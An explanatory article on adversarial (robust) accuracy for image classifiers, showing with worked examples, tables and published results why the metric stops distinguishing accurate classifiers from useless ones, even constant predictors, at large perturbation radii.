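# Why adversarial accuracy fails to separate good from bad models when perturbations are large

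## What does adversarial accuracy measure?

Adversarial accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has made the worst change the rules allow. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the predicted label. When the rules allow only small changes, the score separates classifiers that resist such tampering from those that do not. When they allow large changes, it no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones because of how it is defined.

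A classifier is a function that assigns one label from a fixed list to every input. For an image, the input is a row of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel in a colour picture), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers in this field often use two collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Developers train a classifier on most of a collection and hold back the rest, 10,000 images in both cases, as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

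A model with high clean accuracy can still mislabel images that have been changed very slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly, and used a computer to search for tiny changes that would produce a wrong label. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich". Each altered picture looks the same as its original to the eye. The typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

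### Distance, radius and the formula

Turning this weakness into a score requires a limit on what the attacker may do, and a limit requires a measure of distance between two images $x$ and $x'$. Two measures are common:

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-x'_i| \qquad\qquad \|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

One measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change to any pixel. An attacker with a limit of 0.1 in this measure may change every number in the image by up to 0.1. Another measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance in 784 or 3,072 dimensions, which combines the changes to all the pixels. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST digit white is a change of 1 in both measures, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the first and 2.8 in the second. A limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

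The radius, written ε, is the largest distance that the attacker may move an input. The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions within that distance (the unaltered input itself included):

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d : \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $d$ is the count of numbers in an image. For a classifier $f$ and a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, adversarial accuracy is then

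$$A_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for every } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\big]$$

The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Adversarial accuracy is therefore the fraction of test inputs for which the classifier gives every altered version within the radius the same label as the unaltered input. A single error makes the term 0, so a classifier that errs on one altered version in a billion gets the same score for that input as a classifier that errs on all of them.

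At radius 0, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy because the perturbation set contains only the input itself, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A larger radius adds members to the perturbation set without removing any, so the score never rises as the radius grows. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) express the same quantity by finding the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label for each test input, then counting the inputs for which that size exceeds ε. Plotted against ε, this gives a falling curve for each classifier, and the curves of two classifiers can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the customary radius on CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distance, 17 classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

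### Why researchers score the worst case

Average accuracy under random noise is far easier to compute than adversarial accuracy, but random noise hardly ever produces the changes that make a classifier fail. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that a person could barely read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes chosen to cause errors, at about one sixteenth the size of the noise, reduced accuracy to 0%.

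Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is simplest for a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so its effects cancel on average.

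The "fast gradient sign method" applies the same method to neural networks by moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a simple classifier wrong on 99.9% of the test images and a stronger network wrong on 89.4%. Adding random noise to the training images barely helped the stronger kind of network, which still had an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Training on the altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

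Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the worst case the explicit goal of training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

θ is the network's adjustable numbers, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The attacker chooses a change from $S$ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the result (the outer minimum). If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the quantity the trainer minimizes is one minus adversarial accuracy, taken over all possible inputs instead of a test set.

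Adversarial accuracy matters for security because people who write spam or malware choose their inputs to get past filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives another reason to measure it, which applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly. The paper also treats adversarial accuracy as a measure of the gap between machine and human perception.

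### Attacks and certificates

The formula covers every altered version of an image, which is far too many to check. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so one photograph can have roughly 10^3780 altered versions. Computing the exact score is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by adversarial accuracy. This means every known exact method can become too slow to use as networks grow.

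Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches the perturbation set for a version with a wrong label, and count the test inputs for which it finds none. The search can miss such a version, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, one MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tested at radius 0.3 scored 95.6% against the one-step method, 93.2% against a 40-step search and 89.3% against a 100-step search with 20 random starting points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks in which each attack runs on the inputs where the previous ones failed.

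Certificates give a lower bound on the true adversarial accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's answer. Brau and colleagues describe one of the kinds that require less computation. It applies to a network that computes a score for each label and picks the highest, with a known constant $L$ such that shifting the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ shifts the list of scores by at most $Lr$. (This $L$ is unrelated to the loss above.) If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the label cannot change for any shift smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$. A stable answer can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate reaches ε. It can be lower than the true adversarial accuracy because a proof method can fail on inputs where no change within ε causes an error.

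The gap between the two bounds on the true score varies widely. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three figures for pairs of networks with the same design, one trained to resist attacks and the other trained so that proofs would succeed.

| Test set and radius (largest pixel change) | Training aimed at | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified |
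|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | certificates | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | resisting attacks | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certificates | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | resisting attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

The first network's true adversarial accuracy must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, a range so narrow that the value is effectively known. The second network's accuracy under attack is 93.83%, but its proven lower bound is zero. That zero probably reflects the difficulty of the proof more than any weakness of the network, because the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and settled none of the first ten.

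### The usual radii and the assumption behind them

The radii in that table are the standard limits on the largest change to any pixel, and Mądry and colleagues used both in their 2017 experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. RobustBench adds a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and a limit of 4/255 on the largest pixel change for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. MNIST can have a radius almost ten times that of CIFAR-10 because its pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, and a digit stays legible when black turns to dark grey and white to light grey.

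At these radii, adversarial accuracy separates robust networks from ordinary ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. The 98 networks in the RobustBench ranking for that radius average 87.49% clean and 53.44% adversarial accuracy in the *VanillaBench* survey (Bunzel, 2026), and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% adversarial accuracy. Clean accuracy alone would rank the ordinary network above the most robust one.

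Adversarial accuracy relies on the assumption that altering an input doesn't change its true label, meaning the correct label for the altered input, usually as judged by people. In defining the score, Croce and colleagues say that researchers typically choose the perturbation set so that the original label remains the true label for every altered version. Szegedy and colleagues made the same assumption in 2013, writing that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". If the assumption holds, every point that a classifier loses corresponds to a real mistake.

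However, the formula uses only the original label $y_i$, and it gives a number for any ε. Carlini and colleagues observe that at a radius of 0.5 in the largest-pixel-change measure, an attacker can turn any image solid grey. If the original image showed a cat, a model must still label the grey image "cat" to be scored as correct. The rest of this report examines what happens to the score when the original label may no longer be correct.

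A constant predictor gives the same label to every input, so no change to an input can change its answer. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore its chosen class's share of the test set, however large the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, whose test set holds 1,000 images of each class, that is 10%. On MNIST, a predictor that always answers "1" gets 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. Such a predictor is useless in practice, but training can produce one. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attacker, the networks learned to predict a single fixed class, although ordinary training could have made the same networks accurate.

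## How do a good classifier and a bad one end up with the same score?

For most image networks, researchers can only estimate adversarial accuracy. When each input is a single number, a reader can compute it exactly by hand and see how it changes as the perturbation radius grows.

Suppose a test set has ten inputs. Class A has the numbers −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and class B has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every number, including those outside the test set, has the true label A if it is below 0 and B otherwise. The distance between two numbers is their absolute difference, so an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ may replace an input $x$ with any number from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$.

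Four classifiers take this test:

- The accurate classifier gives A below 0 and B from 0 up. This is the true rule, so it is right about every number on the line.
- The fragile classifier follows the same rule except in ten very thin strips. For each test input $x$, it gives the wrong label to the numbers from $x+0.1$ to $x+0.101$.
- The reversed classifier gives B below 0 and A from 0 up, so it is wrong about every number on the line.
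- The constant predictor gives A to every number.

The fragile classifier is a small-scale version of an ordinary image network. It labels every unaltered test input correctly, but it misclassifies some input very close to each one.

### Working out the scores

At radius 0.5, the attacker can move the input −1 anywhere from −1.5 to −0.5. All of these numbers are below 0, so the accurate classifier labels them all A, which is correct. The attacker can move the input 1 anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, where the accurate classifier always gives the correct label, B. The other eight inputs are further from 0, so the attacker can't change their labels either, and the accurate classifier scores 100%.

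The fragile classifier scores 0% at the same radius. The range from −1.5 to −0.5 contains one of its strips, from −0.9 to −0.899, where it wrongly outputs B. It labels the other 99.9% of the range correctly, and a tester who tried 100 random numbers from the range would have about a 90% chance of missing the strip. But a single error anywhere in the range makes the input count as wrong, and each of the other nine inputs has a strip equally close.

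At radius 1.5, an attacker can move the input −1 anywhere from −2.5 to 0.5. The accurate classifier labels numbers from 0 to 0.5 as B, so it gets this input wrong. It also gets the input 1 wrong, because the attacker can now push it below 0. The attacker can move the input −2 only as far as −0.5, so the classifier still gets it right, along with the remaining seven. The accurate classifier therefore scores 80%.

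The accurate classifier's remaining entries are quicker to compute from the smallest harmful change to each input, as Scionis and colleagues do for images. Here that change is the input's distance from 0. Two inputs lie at each of the distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the score drops by 20 points each time the radius passes one of these distances.

The reversed classifier mislabels every unaltered input. The perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so this classifier scores 0% at every radius. The constant predictor always predicts class A, which makes up 50% of the test set, so it scores 50% at every radius.

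| Adversarial accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Fragile classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant predictor | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### How the ranking changes with the radius

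The accurate classifier and the fragile one have the same clean accuracy, shown in the column for radius 0. At radius 0.5, the fragile classifier's adversarial accuracy is 100 points lower. The score works as researchers intended here, because no input is close enough to 0 for a change of 0.5 to alter its true label. Every point the fragile classifier loses therefore reflects a real mistake.

As the radius grows, the gap between these two classifiers shrinks to 80 points, then 60, 40 and 20, and disappears at 5.5, although neither classifier has changed. A tester looking only at the last column would have no reason to prefer the accurate classifier to the fragile one, or even to the reversed one.

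The constant predictor and the accurate classifier tie at a radius of 3, and the constant predictor scores higher at every larger radius. At 3.5 it scores 50% and the accurate classifier scores 40%, even though the constant predictor does no better than a coin flip on unaltered inputs. At small radii the constant predictor doesn't distort the ranking, because an accurate and robust classifier scores far above 50%.

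The accurate classifier can fall behind even sooner, at a radius of 1.2, when compared with a classifier whose boundary is slightly misplaced. For example, a classifier that gives A to every number below 0.5 labels all ten test inputs correctly but is wrong about the numbers from 0 up to 0.5. At radius 0.75, a perturbation can push the input 1 across its boundary, so it scores 90%, while the accurate classifier scores 100%. At radius 1.2 it still scores 90%, because the next nearest inputs, −1 and 2, are both 1.5 away from its boundary. The accurate classifier scores only 80% at that radius, because perturbations can push both −1 and 1 across its boundary.

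Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that rankings can flip in this way any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, one can construct a set of labelled numbers on a line and two classifiers with perfect clean accuracy, so that one classifier scores higher at every radius on the first list and the other scores higher at every radius on the second. Like the classifiers above, the two in the proof each have a single boundary and differ only in its position.

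Flips also happen on real images at ordinary radii. Risse and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained by a different method to resist attacks. The network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues had the highest adversarial accuracy when pixels could change by 1/255 (62%) and the lowest when they could change by 8/255 (8%). Changing pixels by 8/255 rarely turns a photograph of one thing into a photograph of another, so this flip shows that one network resists tiny changes better and another resists somewhat larger ones better. By contrast, the accurate classifier and the constant predictor flip because the attacker has moved test inputs across 0 into the other class.

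A reader who sees results for only one radius cannot tell whether the models would rank differently at another. Risse and colleagues found 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for a single radius. Some testers have also chosen radii that were too large. Croce and colleagues list "excessively large perturbations" among the faults that Carlini found in DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences.

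### Why three different classifiers tie at zero

At radius 5.5, a classifier that is right about every number gets the same score as one that is wrong about every number, because each input counts as either a full success or a full failure. For example, the attacker can move the input −5 anywhere from −10.5 to 0.5, and a classifier gets 0 for this input if it gives the wrong label, B, to any number in that range. The accurate classifier gives B only to the numbers from 0 to 0.5, less than 5% of the range, while the reversed classifier gives B to all the numbers below 0, more than 95% of it. Both therefore get 0 for this input.

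Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, object to this all-or-nothing rule. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every input. Its adversarial accuracy would be 0%, the same as an undefended model's, and researchers would call it broken. A defence that protected a few inputs completely and did nothing for the rest would score higher. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar example based on the attacker's effort. A defence that an attack can break only after 100 steps is more robust than one it can break in 10, but both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

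The rule is still defensible because an attacker who searches for failures needs only one, so a defence that leaves 1% of them in place may offer little protection. Olivier and Raj also found that a score of zero is usually fair in practice. When they estimated how common harmful changes were around CIFAR-10 images, most of the defences that strong attacks had already broken had not reduced the number at all.

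This argument works only if the failures are real mistakes, and at large radii many of them are not. When the attacker moves −5 to 0.3, the true label changes from A to B. The accurate classifier correctly gives B, but the formula still counts only A as correct. The accurate classifier loses every one of its points in the table this way, because it never mislabels a number. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls changes "consistent" if they preserve the true label, and points out that the standard measure of error also counts inconsistent ones.

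At radius 5.5, the attacker has two ways to make any input count as an error for the fragile classifier. The attacker can move the input into a strip, where the classifier makes a real mistake, or across 0, where the classifier's answer is usually correct but the formula counts it as wrong. If a developer removed all ten strips, the score at radius 0.5 would rise from 0% to 100%, but the score at radius 5.5 would stay at 0%. Someone who measured progress at the larger radius would conclude that removing the strips hadn't helped.

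No classifier could have avoided all the losses at radius 5.5, because the attacker can move both −5 and 5 to 0. If the classifier labels 0 as A, the attack on 5 succeeds, and if it labels 0 as B, the attack on −5 succeeds. No classifier can score above 50% on these ten inputs at that radius, and the constant predictor scores 50%.

Researchers use the fall to zero to check their attack programs. Carlini and colleagues recommend running an attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack should then succeed on every input, if only by turning the input into a genuine member of another class. If it doesn't, the tester has probably applied it incorrectly. A score of 0% is evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't measure the classifier's quality, since an excellent classifier should reach 0% too. The constant predictor is an exception because it stays at 50%.

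### Two published examples

The simplest published example, from Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, has two equally likely points with different labels, no further apart than ε. The classifier with the best clean accuracy labels both points correctly, but its adversarial accuracy is 0% because the attacker can turn either point into the other. A constant predictor has the best adversarial accuracy, 50%, because it gets one of the two points right. Among the ten numbers above, −1 and 1 are such a pair once the radius reaches 2.

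*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde) gives a similar example in the plane, using Euclidean distance. The points (1, 1) and (2, 1) belong to different classes and are 1.0 apart. At radius 1.0, each point lies on the edge of the other's perturbation set, which is a disc. A classifier gets credit for (1, 1) only if it gives the correct label for (1, 1) to every point in the disc around it. That disc includes (2, 1), so the classifier must mislabel (2, 1). A developer who picks the model with the best adversarial accuracy may therefore pick one that gets an unaltered input wrong.

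At radius 0.5 the two discs only touch, and the conflict almost disappears. But a smaller radius also leaves more changes untested. The example has another point at (−2, 1), and a tester who reduces the radius to 0.5 no longer checks what a classifier does between 0.5 and 1.0 away from it. The ten numbers have the same problem. An attacker can move −5 by as much as 4.9 without changing its true label, but must move −1 by less than 1, so a radius small enough for −1 leaves untested most of the changes that preserve the label of −5. Kim and colleagues warn that real attackers can exploit such gaps. They cite experiments by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, who fooled models certified for small radii by making changes that were large in distance but barely altered what the images showed.

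## Why does a constant predictor come out ahead?

A classifier that uses two or more labels must change its prediction somewhere, and a test input counts as an error if the attacker can move it to a point where the prediction is different. A constant predictor loses no inputs this way because its prediction never changes. As the radius grows, other classifiers lose more and more test inputs, until none of them can score higher than the constant predictor. The proof below has three steps, each allowing the attacker smaller perturbations than the one before.

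### When the attacker can reach every input

If the radius is so large that every perturbation set is the whole input space, any classifier that uses at least two labels has an adversarial accuracy of exactly 0, however high its clean accuracy. For each test input with original label $y$, the classifier gives some other input a label other than $y$. The attacker can move the test input there, which counts as an error. A constant predictor still scores its class's share of the test set.

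If pixels range from 0 to 1 and we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel, this happens at a radius of 1, because the attacker can then set every pixel to any value. In Euclidean distance, it happens at a radius of $\sqrt d$, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

It doesn't matter how rarely the classifier changes its answer. A predictor that answers "1" to every possible image except one has an adversarial accuracy of 0% on MNIST at this radius. Changing that one answer to "1" raises the score to 11.35%.

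### When every test input can become the same image

The attacker doesn't need to reach everything. Suppose only that a single input $z$ lies in every perturbation set. The classifier gives $z$ some label $k$. The attacker can turn any test input into $z$, so every test input with a label other than $k$ counts as an error. If $n_j$ is the number of test inputs in class $j$, then

$$A_\varepsilon(f)\le \frac{n_k}{n}\le \max_j \frac{n_j}{n}$$

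The right-hand side is the share of the largest class. A predictor that always names that class gets this score, and no classifier can score higher.

For images, $z$ is the solid grey picture, which lies within 0.5 of every image when distance is measured by the largest pixel change. So no classifier can do better than random guessing at that radius, and Carlini and colleagues use this argument to rule out some published results. The limit is 10% on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 and 11.35% on MNIST. If a tester reports a higher score at radius 0.5, the attack has missed changes that would have fooled the classifier. In Euclidean distance, the grey image is at most $\sqrt d/2$ from any image, so a radius of 14 is enough for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10.

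Most classifiers score well below this limit. A classifier that labels the grey image "cat" can reach 10% only if it also assigns "cat" to every other image within 0.5 of any cat in the test set. Those images include many with no recognizable object and some of other animals.

### When test inputs conflict in pairs

Individual test inputs begin to conflict at much smaller radii. Two test inputs with different labels form a conflicting pair if their perturbation sets overlap, because the attacker can then turn both into the same altered input. The classifier gives that input only one label, so at least one of the two counts as an error.

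For the usual distances, the perturbation sets of two test inputs overlap exactly when the inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the point halfway between them is then within $\varepsilon$ of both. Dohmatob (2020) calls this the midpoint property in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. For two photographs, the halfway point is the image made by averaging their corresponding pixels.

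The number of conflicting pairs can exceed the number of unavoidable errors, because one input can belong to several pairs. Among the ten numbers of the earlier example, there are three conflicting pairs at radius 1.5: −1 with 1, −1 with 2, and −2 with 1. Every pair includes −1 or 1, so a classifier that is wrong on those two inputs can be right on the other eight. We can avoid counting an error twice by choosing conflicting pairs that share no inputs. Such a set of pairs is called a matching. Each pair in a matching forces at least one error, and these errors fall on different inputs, so a matching of $m$ pairs limits every classifier to at most $n-m$ correct inputs out of $n$. The largest matching gives the strictest limit.

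If there are only two classes, some classifier reaches that limit. With $m$ now standing for the size of the largest matching, the best achievable score is

$$\max_f A_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{n-m}{n}$$

The reason is the König–Egerváry theorem, which applies when objects fall into two groups and every link joins a member of one group to a member of the other. In that case, the largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest set of objects that touches every link. Here the objects are test inputs and the links are conflicts. So if the largest matching has $m$ pairs, there are $m$ test inputs that include at least one member of every conflicting pair. If a classifier gives up on those $m$ inputs, no two of the remaining inputs conflict, so it can give each remaining input's label to its entire perturbation set without giving any altered input two labels.

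We can find the $m$ inputs by searching from the class A inputs that the largest matching leaves out. From each class A input it reaches, the search moves to every class B input that conflicts with it, then to that input's partner in the matching, and it stops when it finds no new inputs. We keep the class A inputs that the search reaches and the class B inputs that it doesn't. None of the kept class A inputs conflicts with a kept class B input, because the search would have reached that class B input.

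We now count the discarded inputs. Every discarded A has a partner, because the walk starts from all the A inputs without one. Every discarded B also has a partner, because otherwise swapping the pairs along the walk would produce a larger matching. Its partner is an A that the walk visits, so we keep that A. Each pair in the matching therefore loses at most one member, so we discard at most $m$ inputs.

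In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved the corresponding theorem for two equally common classes. Optimal transport matches one distribution to another so that the average of a value assigned to each pair of points is as low as possible. Here each pair has one input from each class, and its value is 0 if the two inputs conflict and 1 if they don't. If $C$ is the lowest possible average when the two classes are completely paired off, the lowest achievable error rate is $(1-C)/2$. With $k$ test inputs in each class and $m$ conflicting pairs in the best pairing, $C$ is $1-m/k$ and the error rate is $m/2k$, the same as above. They note that on finite sets their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. The transport version also covers continuous distributions, which have no individual inputs to count.

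The calculation requires no classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues tabulate the distance from every input in one class to every input in the other, assign a penalty of 1 to each distance greater than $2\varepsilon$, and give the table to a standard program for assignment problems. The result depends only on the test set and the radius, so better training or a larger network cannot raise it.

### The best achievable score on the ten numbers

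In the ten-number example, class A was −5 to −1 and class B was 1 to 5. Two numbers from different classes conflict if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the largest matching | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best achievable score | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accurate classifier | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
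| Constant predictor | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At every radius in the table up to 2.5, the accurate classifier has the best achievable score. Between those radii, its score can be slightly below the best. At radius 1.2, for example, the only conflicting pair is −1 and 1, so the best achievable score is 90%, and the earlier classifier with its boundary at 0.5 reaches it.

No classifier can beat the constant predictor once the radius reaches 3. The attacker can then pair −5 with 1, −4 with 2, −3 with 3, −2 with 4 and −1 with 5, and move both numbers in each pair to their midpoint, which is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Every classifier misclassifies at least one number from each pair, so it makes at least five errors, and the constant predictor makes exactly five. No single input lies in all ten perturbation sets until radius 5, when −5 and 5 can both reach 0. The grey-image argument therefore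 applies to this test set only from radius 5, although the problem begins at radius 3.

No classifier beats the constant predictor at radius 3.5, but one with higher clean accuracy can get the same score. Consider a classifier that labels every number up to 2.5 as A and every number above it as B. An attacker can't move any class A input past 2.5, so the classifier still gets all five right and scores 50%, the same as the constant predictor. But it also labels 3, 4 and 5 correctly when nobody alters them, so its clean accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for the constant predictor.

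If no model can beat a constant predictor at one perturbation radius, none can at any larger radius, because the constant predictor's adversarial accuracy doesn't change with the radius and the best achievable adversarial accuracy never rises as the radius grows.

### Two bell curves

Ten hand-picked numbers might be a special case, so theorists also work with continuous distributions. Suppose half of all inputs belong to class A and half to class B. Class A follows a bell curve with mean −1 and class B follows one with mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The curves overlap slightly, so no classifier is always right. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy predicts A for inputs below 0 and B for all others, and it serves as the accurate classifier in this example.

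An input $x$ from class B survives an attack of radius ε if $x-\varepsilon$ is still at least 0, which means that $x$ must be at least ε. The probability of this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. Class A gives the same value by symmetry, so this is the classifier's adversarial accuracy. The reversed classifier, which swaps the two labels, is right about a class B input only if $x+\varepsilon$ is below 0. Its adversarial accuracy is $\Phi((-1-\varepsilon)/0.5)$.

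| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Reversed classifier | 2.3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Constant predictor | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best achievable score | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gap between the accurate classifier and the reversed one shrinks from 95 points to 84, 50, 16 and 2. It never closes completely, because a bell curve has some inputs arbitrarily far out, but it soon becomes too small to measure. At radius 3 the accurate classifier scores 0.003%, which is less than one input in a test set of 10,000. Beyond radius 1 the accurate classifier scores below the constant predictor.

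The last row of the table follows from an argument by Bhagoji and colleagues. An attacker can move every input towards the other class by ε. The two bell curves keep their shape, but their means are now only $1-\varepsilon$ from 0. The best classifier for the shifted curves still has its boundary at 0, and it is right with probability $\Phi((1-\varepsilon)/0.5)$. No classifier can do better against the strongest attack than against this one, so this probability is an upper limit on adversarial accuracy, and the accurate classifier reaches it. At radius 1 the shifted curves coincide, so an altered input carries no information about its class, and the limit is 50%, the accuracy of guessing. An attacker with a larger radius can still choose to move inputs by only 1, so the limit stays at 50%.

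The matching argument applies here too. At radius 1, each input $x$ in class A conflicts with $x+2$ in class B, and the two are equally likely. In the ten-number example, adding 6 to the numbers in class A gave the numbers in class B, and no classifier could beat the constant predictor once the radius reached 3, half that distance.

In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) identified every optimal classifier for two equal bell curves, apart from trivial variations. The boundary at the midpoint is optimal when the perturbation is at most half the distance between the means, and the two constant predictors are optimal when it is at least half. Dohmatob had remarked that the best classifier for unaltered data may not be the best under attack, and gave two bell curves with the same spread as an example. Frank's result implies that, with equal classes, this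 happens only when the perturbation is larger than half the distance, where a constant predictor does better.

With many dimensions, the best classifier also depends on how distance is measured. If each class is a round cloud and the attacker's limit is Euclidean, the best boundary is the same at every radius below half the distance between the centres. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best classifier can change with the radius. Suppose the class averages differ by 0.2 in some coordinate. An attacker with radius 0.1 can make that coordinate's distribution identical in both classes, so the best classifier at that radius ignores the coordinate, even though using it would help on unaltered inputs.

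### When one class is larger than the other

The counting argument for matchings also applies when the classes differ in size. A matching cannot have more pairs than the smaller class has members, so always predicting the larger class is optimal exactly when every input in the smaller class can be matched with a different input in the larger class. For example, suppose a test set has 95 healthy scans and 5 diseased ones. Once the radius is large enough for the 5 diseased scans to conflict with 5 different healthy ones, no predictor can beat the 95% adversarial accuracy of always answering "healthy".

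For bell curves of unequal size, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the exact optimum. Suppose the curve with mean 1 now holds a share $\pi$ of the inputs, less than half, and everything else stays as before. Their formula puts the best boundary at

$$c=\frac{0.25\,\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When the two classes are the same size, the logarithm is 0 and the boundary stays at 0. When they differ in size, the boundary lies on the smaller class's side and moves further that way as ε approaches 1. The next table gives the results when the smaller class holds 20% of the inputs.

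| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best boundary | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.87 | none |
| Best achievable score | 98.3% | 88.8% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Its score on the smaller class alone | 95.1% | 62.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Boundary at 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 65.5% | 50% |
| Constant predictor | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As with equal classes, no classifier beats the constant predictor from radius 1 onward, but the constant predictor overtakes the classifier with its boundary at 0 at a radius of about 0.58. The best classifier also comes to resemble a constant predictor well before radius 1. At 0.8, it scores half a point higher than the constant predictor and gets almost none of the smaller class right. A developer who chose models by their score at that radius would therefore favor models that neglect the smaller class.

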